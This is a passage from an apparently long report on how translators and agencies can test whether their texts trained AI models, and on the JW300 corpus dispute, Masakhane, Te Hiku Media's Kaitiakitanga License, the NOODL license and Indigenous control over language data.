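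The result depends on how well the suspected documents match the ones known to be unused. Scientific papers that the model had not been trained on also became more probable, apparently because it had been trained on other scientific papers. This increase was nearly twice the effect of training on a paper itself. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused papers with posts from the question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. An agency that compared its medical manuals with news articles could make the same mistake if the developer had trained on somebody else's medical manuals.

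Repetition makes detection easier here too. The test caught 6% of scientific papers that the model had read once, 14% after two readings, 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the later figures come from about 100 pairs each. After the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

Testers without a comparison model do much worse. In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using training and unused documents matched for quality, date and vocabulary where possible. They scored each test by the chance that it ranks a random training document above a random unused one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best tests averaged 0.68. Scores changed by up to 0.42 when the researchers deliberately made the two groups different.

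Commercial chatbots are even harder to test, because they often return only text, without probabilities. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, work around this by giving the model the start of a passage, asking repeatedly for the next word, and measuring how close its guesses come to the real one. They applied the method to versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5. However, their training examples described events from 2015 and 2016, while their unused examples described events from 2025, so a model may do better on the older passages just because it has read about the events elsewhere. On Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, the method scored between 0.70 and 0.75 on Wikipedia passages split by date. It scored 0.65 on a near-identical model when both groups of passages came from the same Wikipedia dataset.

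Use of a translation is easier to detect when a developer has fine-tuned an engine on it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining and often repeats it several times, so it leaves a stronger trace. An agency that suspects a rival of fine-tuning an engine on the agency's translation memory therefore has a better chance of finding out than a subtitler who suspects that a general chatbot was pretrained on their subtitles.

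### Published translations

A chatbot can recognise a book from a translation it never trained on, so recognition alone doesn't show that it trained on a particular literary translator's work. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with passages from 20 English novels, their published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations, and new machine translations into six languages, such as Sesotho and Tahitian, in which the researchers found no published version. GPT-4o named the book and author for 92% of the English passages, 83% of the published translations and 69% of the new translations, which it can't have trained on.

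Names explain much of this, since a character's name often stays the same in translation. Across all the models tested, masking the names cut recognition from 47% to 13% for published translations and from 37% to 7% for new ones. The remaining gap might mean that the models had read the published translations, but it could just as easily mean that they understand Spanish better than Tahitian. A new Spanish translation of the same passages would have been a fairer comparison, but Srivastava and colleagues didn't make one.

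Similar wording is also ambiguous evidence that a translation was used in training. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) examines LLM translations of Galen, an ancient Greek physician, including a work with two published English translations. The LLMs' wording was closer to one of these, from the Loeb Classical Library, in 67% to 73% of comparisons. But BLEU scores against both translations were between 13 and 36, and the researchers would expect more than 50 from verbatim copying. The closer match to the Loeb edition could come from training on it, or from its style resembling the way LLMs translate.

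Overlap between a model's output and a reference translation is convincing evidence of training on that reference when a good translator couldn't plausibly have produced it. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) tests Bloomz, a version of the open model BLOOM whose training data included the FLORES test translations. Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 BLEU on FLORES when translating into languages such as Portuguese and Tamil. Even from Ewe and Maori, which it doesn't support, it scored above 10 into a few languages and beat Llama, the comparison model. A model that handles the source language poorly but still produces much of the reference wording was probably trained on the reference.

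An LLM also allows a test that a dedicated engine doesn't, because it can continue a translation without seeing the original. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran it on 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. That sounds low, but it requires the model to give each token a probability of about 87% on average, since

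$$0.87^{50} \approx 0.1\%$$

Text that a model hasn't memorized almost never scores that high. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had memorized the first Harry Potter book so thoroughly that researchers could extract nearly all of it from its first few words. Such output is strong evidence of training, whatever courts decide about its legal weight. But most models hadn't memorized most of the books the researchers tested, even though many had trained on the collection those books came from.

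*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports a similar result for TildeOpen, an LLM for European languages. In a test by its developers, the model rarely reproduced the second half of a training document when given the first. For one long Estonian medical text, the output was partly similar to the original. That text had occurred three times in the Estonian data and twice in the parallel data, as well as in translation in other languages.

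### What an owner can show

The translator of a very popular novel has the best chance of finding out, at least when the model's weights can be downloaded. If the model is given a passage from the published Spanish translation, without the English, and continues it word for word for several pages, coincidence isn't a plausible explanation, because two translators wouldn't make the same choices for that long. If it doesn't, the translator has learned almost nothing, because a model can be trained on a book without memorizing it.

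An agency can test its whole translation memory at once, but for comparison it needs similar translations that the developer certainly didn't have. It could keep back a random tenth of its segments from every delivery, although few agencies will have done this before a dispute. Hisamoto and colleagues also mention planting "watermark sentences", whose distinctive features would influence an engine trained on them. These would probably need to occur several times to leave a detectable trace, and a developer who removes duplicates or odd-looking pairs might delete them. An agency also can't put strange sentences into a manual that a client intends to publish.

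A freelancer who translated one washing machine manual can prove almost nothing about whether it was used in training without inside access to the system. The manual probably appears once or a few times in the data, most of its sentences are ordinary, and the freelancer has no comparison model.

A successful test doesn't show where the developer got the text. The same subtitles may be in a licensed collection, on OpenSubtitles.org and in a web crawl, and only the developer's records can show which copy it used and on what terms. None of these tests can prove that a developer did not use a text.

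When the training data is open, people can search it for a translation. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) checked a test set of 50 translations of ancient Egyptian against the training set. Exact matching found 15 of the 50, and ignoring punctuation and capital letters added one more. A looser search for shared passages flagged 25, so someone would still have to judge how much similarity counts as the same translation.

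If developers had to list the corpora they train on, a subtitler whose files are in OpenSubtitles could tell whether they were used, because anyone can download and search that corpus. The list would not be enough for an agency whose translation memory was never public, which would need someone to search the developer's own data for its segments.

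## What happened when the owner of the JW300 corpus refused permission?

The Jehovah's Witnesses own the text in JW300. After they objected, the corpus was removed from OPUS and a large community of African researchers stopped using it. Copies of the corpus still exist, as do models trained on it. Researchers who used JW300 named it in their papers, so no membership test was needed to identify them.

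### Three hundred languages from one website

The Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination based in the US, publish their magazines *The Watchtower* and *Awake!* online in hundreds of languages. Željko Agić and Ivan Vulić (2019) crawled the site, split the articles into sentences and matched them automatically across languages. They reported that the resulting corpus, JW300, covered more than 300 languages, with an average of about 100,000 sentence pairs per language pair. In total it had 109 million sentences from 1.33 million articles.

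The articles cover more than scripture. For example, the 8 January 2000 issue of *Awake!* had pieces on coffee and cholesterol, insects, learning a foreign language, and surgery without blood transfusions, which Witnesses refuse.

JW300 added little for large languages. According to *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (2021), it had 2.1 million English–German pairs when OPUS already had over 100 million. For Afrikaans and Croatian, however, JW300 had 990,000 pairs and OPUS only 300,000. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) counts more than 100 African languages in the corpus. For Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation* (2021) took 459,871 sentence pairs with English from JW300, about 15 times as many as the 30,760 it took from the Bible.

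On their conference poster, Agić and Vulić gave the license as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish". CC-BY-NC-SA is a Creative Commons license that lets anyone reuse a work non-commercially if they credit the source and share the result on the same terms. The "-ish" left unclear how far those terms applied. By 2021 the Twi researchers were describing the dataset, without that qualifier, as freely available for all non-commercial use.

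Only a text's owner can license it, though, so Agić and Vulić could at most license their own work of matching the sentences. The owner's terms of use also already prohibited posting articles from its website elsewhere online, as The Watchtower's *Questions From Readers* (2018) reminded members in April 2018, more than a year before JW300 came out.

### Masakhane asks a lawyer

Masakhane, a volunteer community that builds language technology for African languages, had a network of more than 2,000 African researchers by 2024. According to Teresa Hackett of Electronic Information for Libraries, which campaigns for access to knowledge, Masakhane's young developers across the continent picked the language they wanted to work on, extracted its sentence pairs from JW300 and trained a translation model on them. Okorie (2025) reports in *The fair dealing/fair use landscape for artificial intelligence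 innovation and computational research* that the community developed 45 models this way, translating from English into 32 African languages.

As interest in the project grew, Masakhane asked the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) in Nairobi for legal advice. CIPIT found a copyright notice on the Witnesses' website that expressly prohibited text and data mining. CIPIT then asked the Witnesses for permission on Masakhane's behalf. They declined, and Masakhane stopped using the data.

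The dates are less clear, partly because the Jehovah's Witnesses refused twice, once by asking for the corpus to be taken down and once by turning down Masakhane's request.

JW300 was still on OPUS in September 2021, when Haddow and colleagues counted the sentence pairs there and found that the English–Fon data came entirely from it. In a footnote to their survey, which was revised in December 2021 and accepted in February 2022, they reported that the publishers had asked for the corpus to be withdrawn for breach of copyright. Palen-Michel and colleagues described it as unavailable in June 2022. It was therefore removed from OPUS between September 2021 and June 2022, probably before the spring.

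Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, dates Masakhane's legal advice to 2023, citing Hackett's report. That report gives no date for the advice. It covers a conference held in Pretoria from 23 to 27 January 2023, where researchers described the JW300 case. A 2023 date would leave only about three weeks for the legal check, the request and the refusal, so they more likely happened in 2022 or earlier. None of these accounts establishes whether Masakhane's request came before or after the withdrawal from OPUS, or whether one led to the other.

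Doubts about the corpus may be older. In March 2021 a contestant in a Yoruba translation competition on Zindi, an African data science platform, asked whether JW300 was still allowed, because a competition on classifying Malawian news had barred it (AkashPB, 2021, *JW300 usage allowed*). The post doesn't give the reason for the ban, which may have covered all outside data. In May another contestant in the Yoruba competition asked how to open the JW300 files.

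### What researchers lost, and what they use now

Okorie and Marivate (2024) write in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* that the withdrawal had a major impact on language technology for African languages. They don't measure the impact, but the numbers for Yoruba and Fon make the claim plausible. They also say the owner removed the dataset from the public domain, which is misleading because JW300 was publicly available but its text was always under copyright.

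No single corpus has replaced JW300. Researchers have built smaller datasets for particular languages, and Haddow and colleagues list new ones that pair English with Yoruba, Igbo and Luganda. CIPIT's *“AI for Good” Case 1* describes a shift within Masakhane toward data that communities generate themselves. One Masakhane project produced text and speech datasets for languages of Uganda, Tanzania and Kenya, partly from voice recordings that people contributed for free. KenCorpus, a separate community project for Kenyan languages, had more than 500,000 downloads by 2024.

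News text is another replacement. Palen-Michel and colleagues built their Voice of America collection, which is in the public domain, partly because restrictively licensed sources are difficult to work with. The collection is cleaner than crawled text but has almost no translations. Web mining now supplies far more English–Fon pairs than JW300 did, though many are faulty.

These sources are legally safer than JW300, and some cover everyday subjects better. But JW300 had the same articles in hundreds of languages, so a developer could train a system to translate between two African languages without going through English. None of the replacements offers that on the same scale.

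### Copies and models that outlived the corpus

A takedown removes data only from the site that carries it out. According to the notice on OPUS for HPLT, a web-crawled corpus, contested sources will be removed from the next release. Copies of the current release that people have already downloaded will still contain them.

This seems to have happened with JW300. *MMTAfrica* (2022), a project on translation among African languages, named JW300 as its first source of parallel text in April 2022, when the corpus was probably no longer on OPUS. A copy that pairs English with many other languages stayed on a public dataset-sharing site, where it was downloaded 1,266 times in one month. Its uploaders suggest using it to train models that compare sentences across languages, the kind of model web mining depends on.

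The same magazines also reach developers who have never heard of JW300. Hutchinson cites an audit of a preliminary version of MADLAD-400, a text collection extracted from 2022 web crawls. The auditors found significant amounts of Jehovah's Witnesses text in 37 of its 498 languages. The audit led to changes in the collection, so the final version may contain less. Finland's Language Bank (Kielipankki) also lists *Jehovah's Witnesses Magazines 2010-2016*, a corpus harvested from the Witnesses' site, as available soon.

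Hackett reports that Masakhane's models still exist, although the community no longer uses the dataset. Deleting JW300 doesn't change the models, because a trained model doesn't need its training data to run. Training also spreads the effect of each sentence pair across the model, so the model has no separate part for the Witnesses' sentences that somebody could remove.

The reliable way to remove the influence of JW300's sentences from a model is to retrain it without them. For a Yoruba system trained only on JW300 and the Bible, this would leave 6% of the original pairs, all of them scripture. The Yoruba researchers also used JW300's Yoruba sentences for back-translation, which produced more pairs that someone deleting the original corpus could easily overlook.

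Whether the owner could demand that such a model be deleted depends on whether the model counts as a copy, and the Munich and London courts have given different answers.

### The case for a right to research

Kathleen Siminyu, an AI researcher at Masakhane, said with some bitterness that the answer "was still a blatant no," even after a plea and a demonstration of the good the work had done.

The researchers argue that copyright blocked work that threatened nobody's income. The Witnesses give their magazines away, and nobody would use a translation model instead of reading *The Watchtower*. The languages affected also have few other sources of parallel text. A developer who can't use one German source can find many others, but in 2021 a developer who wanted English–Fon pairs from OPUS had only JW300.

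Participants at the Pretoria conference, "A Right to Research in Africa?", wanted African governments to make clear in law what researchers may do, so that researchers wouldn't have to depend on an owner's goodwill. In March 2023 the copyright committee of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, adopted a work program on exceptions, based on a proposal by the African countries. The program's topics include text and data mining and cross-border research.

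Melissa Omino, then CIPIT's acting director, pointed out that the answer for JW300 depends on the country. Omino compared the US, Kenya and Ghana, and Okorie examines the law in South Africa and Nigeria. With the EU and Japanese rules, this is roughly how a university researcher training a non-commercial model on the Witnesses' text would stand:

| Where | Can the researcher train without permission? |
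|---|---|
| EU | Yes, under the research exception, even though the website prohibits mining |
| Japan | Generally yes |
| US | Probably, with a reasonable fair use argument |
| Nigeria | Arguably, since a new law lists non-commercial research as a permitted purpose |
| South Africa | Arguably, since research is a permitted purpose if the use is fair |
| Kenya | Uncertain, under a more limited exception |
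| Ghana | No comparable exception |

No court in Nigeria or South Africa has decided what "research" means in these laws. Masakhane has members in many of these countries, so the same download could be lawful for one volunteer and an infringement for another. Following the strictest law is the safe choice for a shared project, and Masakhane gave up the data for all its members.

However, a right to train wouldn't have kept JW300 online, because most of these rules let researchers copy and analyze text but not share it publicly. Every team would have had to crawl the Witnesses' site and match the sentences itself, which is hardest for small teams. To help Masakhane much, a right to research would also have to let researchers share copies with each other.

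### The case for the publisher

None of the accounts gives the Witnesses' reasons for refusing Masakhane. Their 2018 article explains why they don't allow reposting, but it appeared before JW300 and isn't about data mining. It gives three main reasons. Opponents had posted the publications on their own sites to attract Witnesses and sow doubt. Others had used the material in advertisements, in mobile apps and on products for sale. And if the publisher tolerated some copying, courts might not help it stop the rest.

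These are good reasons to want the corpus off OPUS, where anyone could download the articles and alter them, but weaker reasons to refuse Masakhane. A publisher that grants one group a written license isn't tolerating unlicensed copying, so it could still sue other people. The publisher could also have allowed Masakhane to train on the corpus but not republish it.

The worry about commercial use is more substantial. Masakhane shares its work openly, and the license on its East African datasets permits commercial use. If Masakhane released models trained on the magazines under similar terms, a company could use those models in a paid product, and the publisher would have no practical way to prevent it.

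A publisher doesn't have to show that it would lose money, either. Hutchinson notes that people often translate religious texts to attract new followers, and that using them as data gives the translations a different purpose. A religious body might reasonably object to this even if it loses no money. The restrictions in Watchtower's *Terms of Use* for its app suggest that it wants people to read its material but not to build things with it. Users may download texts for personal, non-commercial use and send copies to others, but may not distribute the texts as part of any software or distribute tools made to scrape them.

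Okorie and Marivate quote an Igbo saying that people always recommend sharing property when it isn't theirs. They apply it to outsiders who press African communities to make their data open, but the Witnesses could also apply it to the researchers.

The researchers' argument is stronger for training on the text than for distributing it. Training on the magazines takes no readers or income from the Witnesses, and it helps people whose languages have little other training data. But posting all the text for anyone to download takes away the publisher's control over its articles. Haddow and colleagues conclude from the case that researchers should not assume religious texts are free to use, and should ask the publisher when the license is unclear.

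### When the owner says yes

Requests for permission aren't always refused outright. Vukosi Marivate's research group at the University of Pretoria spent years seeking permission to use news from the South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC), the public broadcaster, to build tools for South African languages. Okorie reports that a former SABC board member thought staff might fear giving away future revenue, because the broadcaster got about 80% of its money from commercial sources and only 3% from the state.

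After the Pretoria conference, the group sent the SABC a detailed proposal dated 5 April 2023. The SABC was now willing to grant a free license for the research, but wouldn't let the researchers pass the rights on to anyone else. It would also own any translations made with the resulting tools and any labeled datasets that it thought could be sold. These terms would have defeated much of the purpose, because the group had planned to release its data and models for other researchers to use.

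Okorie argues that researchers at public institutions don't need a license to use material from a public broadcaster such as the SABC, because South Africa's copyright exception for research should cover it. The public pays for part of this material, and the SABC has a legal duty to serve the country's languages, so the argument is stronger against the SABC than against the Witnesses, a private religious body with no such duty.

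## Can a language community control the use of its texts?

When the Jehovah's Witnesses refused Masakhane's request, they decided the matter for every language in JW300. Speakers of Yoruba or Fon had no say, and copyright law didn't entitle them to one. Some Indigenous and African groups argue for data sovereignty, the right of a people to govern the data it produces or that others collect about it, whoever holds the copyright. In practice, communities can control data they collect and store themselves, but they have little power over text already on the web.

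### What copyright leaves out

Because copyright belongs to authors or to whoever acquired their rights, a language community as such holds no copyright in the texts written in its language. Copyright also expires, so anyone may copy a Bible translation by a missionary who died in 1850, even if speakers of the language object. Copyright does not cover a language's vocabulary or grammar either.

Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognizes Indigenous peoples' right to control their cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literatures, but the declaration isn't a binding treaty. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, calls the lack of enforceable intellectual property rights a formidable barrier. New Zealand's Privacy Act doesn't fill the gap, because it gives privacy rights to individuals,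 not groups.

### Guardians instead of owners

The best-known alternative comes from the Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network that Kukutai helped found, describes data as a living *taonga*, or treasure. Its charter asserts Māori rights in data and calls for safeguards, accurate collection and a Māori role in governing the places that store the data. It also supports Māori-run digital infrastructure and businesses.

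The legal argument starts from the Treaty of Waitangi (1840), which New Zealand regards as its founding document. The treaty upholds Māori authority over their taonga (treasures), and New Zealand law recognizes the Māori language as a taonga. The network and the national forum of tribal leaders hold that this authority also covers data, but no New Zealand statute extends it that far.

The central idea is *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. A guardian looks after data for the people it came from and makes sure they benefit, whereas an owner may sell it or lock it away. In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), Te Hiku Media, a radio station that belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, calls itself a guardian of its recordings. It also warns that fear of exploitation can lead people to withhold knowledge even from their own community.

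Much of the distrust has historical roots. From 1867 the law allowed schools to teach Māori children only in English, and some beat pupils who spoke Māori. Later, as Māori moved to the cities, the share who spoke the language fell from 90% to 12% within a generation, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). When companies such as Duolingo began seeking Māori data for language-learning products, Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, complained that the data would help "the very people that beat that language out of our mouths". Duolingo had no part in that suppression, but Jones's economic point holds if speakers supply the data and then have to pay for the product.

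The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, state a similar position for Indigenous data in general. They complement the FAIR principles, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A corpus can meet all the FAIR conditions without benefiting the people who speak the language.

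### How Te Hiku gathered its data

Te Hiku has archived its broadcasts since 1990, including interviews with elders who grew up speaking Māori. The local tribes allowed it to put the archive online. Te Hiku built its own website to host it because uploading the recordings to YouTube or Facebook would have given those companies rights to reuse them.

To build a speech recognition system, Te Hiku needed recordings matched with text, but few people knew the language well enough to transcribe recordings of elders. Te Hiku instead gave learners prepared sentences to read aloud and offered $5,000 to the community group that submitted the most recordings. In ten days, about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech, with Te Hiku's assurance that they would still own their audio.

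By 2024 the training data had grown to about 5,000 hours, and the share of words the system got wrong had fallen from 27% to 10%, as Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*. Te Hiku's language specialists can also hold back a new version. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce *wh* as *h*, and one version that improved the average error rate began to write *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which means nothing. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had caused the problem, and didn't release the model until it had corrected it, partly with 90 hours of regional Māori speech. A developer who looked only at the average could have missed this error, which affected the speakers who had supplied the archive.

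Nearly all of this concerns speech, and only some of it applies to parallel text. Like machine translation, speech recognition learns from paired data, so a community could collect translations in the same way, by asking volunteers to translate prepared sentences and telling them what the sentences are for. Control over existing material is harder to replicate, because Te Hiku holds a unique archive, whereas others have already published most of the parallel text in small languages. A translation may also be in the community's language but have content from elsewhere, as with the Māori version of an English manual.

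### What the license permits

Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga License gives access to data only to organizations that agree to respect Māori values, use the data only as its contributors consented, and pass any benefits back to Māori. Unlike a Creative Commons license, it gives applicants no automatic right to the data. The *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers Te Hiku's transcription tool, lets Te Hiku grant access at its discretion under Māori custom.

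Another version of the Kaitiakitanga License covers Papa Reo, the online service through which other developers use Te Hiku's language tools. Developers must first sign a binding agreement that, according to Kukutai, forbids using the tools for surveillance or tracking, building Māori corpora, mining Māori data, or anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty. Without the ban on corpora, a company could run thousands of hours of broadcasts through the service and train its own system on the transcripts. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who submit data remain its guardians and decide whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service.

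Jones told Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, that Te Hiku has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialize its data. It has also let data scientists go because, in Jones's words, they "just want access to our data". It gives priority to Indigenous communities and people who work with them, according to *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*. One researcher from the Cook Islands, whose language is related to Māori, built on the Māori data and reached roughly 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of local recordings.

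Despite this, OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022, a system that transcribes speech in many languages, including Māori, and translates it into English. Its training data included 1,381 hours of Māori from the web. Te Hiku's staff responded with *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni et al., 2023). Its main questions, as Willison (2023) quotes them, were where the developers got their Indigenous data and who gave them the right to build on it and release the result. OpenAI didn't respond to Chandran's request for comment.

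### What speakers in the Americas said

Te Hiku's position isn't necessarily typical. Mager, Mager and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages*, surveyed 22 language activists, teachers and community leaders from Indigenous peoples of the Americas, including speakers of Quechua, Aymara, Nahua and Zapotec. Three of the 12 questions asked about the participants themselves, and the rest covered rules on sharing data, the involvement of speakers, the benefits and dangers of machine translation, and good research practice. The researchers also interviewed two participants at length, a Mixe activist and a Chatino linguist.

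To the researchers' surprise, most participants viewed machine translation of their languages positively. They wanted high-quality translations, open access to the results and resources, and close collaboration with the community during the research. Seventeen of the 22 said their community had no restrictions on sharing its language with outsiders. One wrote, "No one has the right to restrict the spread of the language."

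The participants were a small group of volunteers whom the researchers found online, partly through personal contacts, so the survey probably missed people without internet access or interest in the subject. Mager and colleagues state that the participants spoke for themselves and not for their peoples. The survey is still good evidence against assuming that Indigenous speakers generally want to keep their languages out of translation systems. It does not support collecting the data without involving speakers, since the participants asked for collaboration.

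Mager and colleagues also explain why some text is sensitive. Some communities have encoded secret parts of their religion in their language. In Zoquipan, a community in western Mexico to which the lead researcher belongs, a Bible translation by the missionary organization SIL contributed to a conflict between Christians and others. Such translations often end up in corpora.

### A license with different terms for rich countries

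Te Hiku decides each request separately, which takes staff and time. African researchers have tried to write similar aims into a standard license that anyone can attach to a dataset. Okorie and Omino (2025) argue for such a license in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*. Ordinary open licenses give everyone the same rights, but a large company has the computers, engineers and money to turn a free corpus into a product within months, while a university group in Kenya may still be applying for funds.

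In an invented story based on conversations with African researchers, a group builds language data for 20 African languages, and its funder releases the data with all rights waived. A global company uses the data to build a translation tool, which it sells at a price that the schools and start-ups that contributed can't afford.

The story shows how equal terms can lead to unequal benefits, but not how often this happens. The data stays free after the company uses it, so the contributors are no worse off than if the company had never used it, unless its product drives local tools out of the market. The stronger complaint is that it is unfair for the people who did the unpaid work to get none of the gain.

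Okorie and Omino also draw on a 2022 ruling by South Africa's Constitutional Court in a case brought by Blind SA. The court held that copyright law could not treat blind and sighted readers alike by requiring permission for accessible copies. The ruling answers the objection that fair terms must be identical for everyone, but the analogy is limited because the court removed a burden from disadvantaged readers, whereas a tiered license adds one for rich users.

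Their solution is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), which they launched with colleagues in September 2024. The main clauses below are based on their article and on CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*. "Local users" means users from Africa and other developing countries.

| Clause | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Free use | Local users may use, change and share the data without paying, within developing countries |
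| Payment | Other users must pay royalties or provide another benefit before using the data, such as access to computers or a joint project |
| Sales | Local users may sell products based on the data only outside developing countries |
| Changed versions | Everyone must share them under the same or a compatible license |
| Credit | Everyone must keep the names and copyright notices that the provider supplied |
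| Exports | Local users who send the data to a richer country must verify where the recipient is |
| Quality | The provider gives no guarantee that the data is accurate or suitable |
| Breach | The license ends automatically, but revives if the user corrects the breach within 30 days |
| Change of status | If a country stops counting as developing, its users have five years to comply with the new terms |

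The license comes with a "split sheet", borrowed from the music business, where contributors agree at the start on each person's percentage share of the work. The IPKat (2024) acknowledges that collaborators don't always agree on their shares, and suggests that communities set customary splits for different kinds of data.

The sales clause could hurt the people it is meant to help. A start-up in Nairobi that built a translator for Dholuo, a language of western Kenya, could charge customers in London but not in Kisumu, where far more people need it. The clause is meant to keep the tool affordable, but somebody has to pay for servers and updates. Okorie and Omino don't make clear whether a foreign company that has paid royalties faces the same limit. If it doesn't, it would have an advantage over the start-up in Kenya.

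In 2025 Maseno University in Kenya became the first institution to apply the license, using it for Dholuo datasets, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*. It is too early to tell whether foreign users will pay or choose other data.

### Who speaks for a language?

Te Hiku answers to five tribes, but people speak Māori throughout New Zealand. In 2018 Lionbridge offered to pay Māori speakers to help develop speech recognition, and Te Hiku objected publicly that Māori should lead such work (1News, *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational's forays*, 2018). Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist who praises Te Hiku's work, pointed out that Te Hiku had a conflict of interest because it was building the same kind of technology.

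Te Hiku's right to set terms for its own archive is easy to defend, because the tribes agreed to the archive and the contributors trusted Te Hiku with their voices. Jones also says that Māori should decide whether Apple's Siri speaks Māori. That is much harder to put into practice, since it would let some speakers overrule others who want to sell their recordings or use the product. No body could credibly give or refuse permission for all speakers of Yoruba, who number in the tens of millions across several countries.

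Taiuru has proposed five further licenses that build on Te Hiku's and follow the traditional Māori order of authority. These may help where a recognized tribal authority exists. The Nwulite license doesn't require one because it gives control to whoever provides the dataset. It can therefore work for Yoruba or Dholuo, but the provider could be a small team that most speakers have never heard of.

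### Would restrictions leave a language without tools?

Lionbridge replied to Te Hiku that technology often leaves out minority languages and that Lionbridge's work was important for the future of Māori. Te Hiku's results are a good answer for Māori, because Te Hiku built a working system without giving its data away. But Māori has advantages that most small languages lack, including government funding, a familiar alphabet and enough speakers to record hundreds of hours in days, whereas the Makah language of the northwestern US has about a dozen speakers left.

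Papa Reo is partly an attempt to solve this problem. The seven-year project is meant to let smaller Indigenous communities create their own speech tools while keeping control of their data, according to the Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* (November 2025). Even so, Jones accepts that Te Hiku will eventually need large technology companies for people to use Māori on their phones.

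The objection also assumes that a language needs the tools. Moorkens and Jannet quote the researcher Paullada's 2020 remark that Western discussions of endangered languages "uncritically treat the development of technologies for low-resource languages as a social good". Colonial governments and missionaries used translation to change the people they ruled, and machine translation can flood a small language with foreign material. Thompson and colleagues' findings suggest this is already happening on the web.

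Most participants in Mager and colleagues' study would nevertheless welcome machine translation, and the paper gives a concrete use for it. Mexico and Bolivia recognize Indigenous languages as national languages, which obliges them to translate laws and official documents into those languages, but they haven't done so. A system that helped human translators do this work would give speakers something they are already entitled to. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American technologist, says that people whose languages new technology doesn't support will be shut out of the digital economy.

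Paullada warns against assuming that translation technology is beneficial. These replies instead address the claim that it is harmful in itself, which Paullada doesn't make. The warning matters most when a developer uses the assumed benefit to justify not asking the community. The same corpus might help a Quechua speaker read a law and help an outsider read the text of a ceremony that was never meant for outsiders.

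### Can anyone enforce such a license?

In 2022 the Pulitzer Center reported that only Te Hiku had used the Kaitiakitanga License, and that people doubted whether it was enforceable. The signed agreement for Papa Reo is easier to enforce because it binds a known user and Te Hiku can cut off access. Dakacha, in *IP and Data Rights in Africa's Digital Economy* (2025), notes that intellectual property law often does not cover raw data, so many African start-ups rely only on contracts.

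A contract doesn't bind someone who finds a copy of the text elsewhere. Similarly, federally recognized Native American tribes can restrict data collection on their reservations but not beyond them. Where the law permits training, as copyright exceptions in Japan and the EU often do, a developer may not need a license.

Okorie and Omino admit that owners who publish data under an open license may be unable to trace people who break its terms. They want governments to set a standard for AI developers, which none of the licenses can replace. Some public funders have begun to adopt the vocabulary of data sovereignty. Te Māngai Pāho, a New Zealand agency that funds Māori broadcasting projects, defines Māori data sovereignty in its *2026 TMP Standard Terms and Conditions* (2026), updated in August. A funder can bind the producers it pays to such terms, but not a company that crawls their programs.

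A cheaper option is for communities to attach Traditional Knowledge labels to material in public collections, showing who it came from and how they want others to treat it. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have done this for wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. The labels have no legal force, but they help researchers who want to act properly and otherwise wouldn't know whom to ask.

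### The cost to sharing

Small-language research depends on combining data from many projects, and special licenses make that harder. One Masakhane project released its data under a Creative Commons license that requires changed versions to keep the same license. The Nwulite license also requires changed versions to use its own terms or compatible ones. Unless the two licenses count as compatible, nobody can legally publish a merged corpus. Okorie and Omino concede that each new license adds to the confusion.

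The export clause would also make it hard to put such a corpus on OPUS, where anyone can download files without giving a location. CIPIT defines a local user as a citizen and resident of a developing country, so a Kenyan doctoral student in Germany might have to negotiate payment to use Dholuo data. Okorie and Omino define the favored group more loosely, as users "in or from" developing countries, and accept that geography is only one possible criterion. A rule based on the user's income or purpose would fit their argument better, since location is an unreliable sign of wealth and a rich company can open an office in Nairobi.

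Open release also has a drawback if it makes people unwilling to contribute. Te Hiku collected its 310 hours so quickly partly because people trusted it to protect them, and Caleb Moses, a data scientist on the project, doubts that anyone but a Māori organization could have done it. Mozilla's Common Voice, which collects voice recordings for public datasets that anyone can download for any purpose, began exploring a license closer to Te Hiku's in 2021. Kathleen Siminyu, who worked on Common Voice, wanted to be able to tell contributors that they would have a say in how others use their recordings.

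## How can the origin and contents of a corpus be documented?

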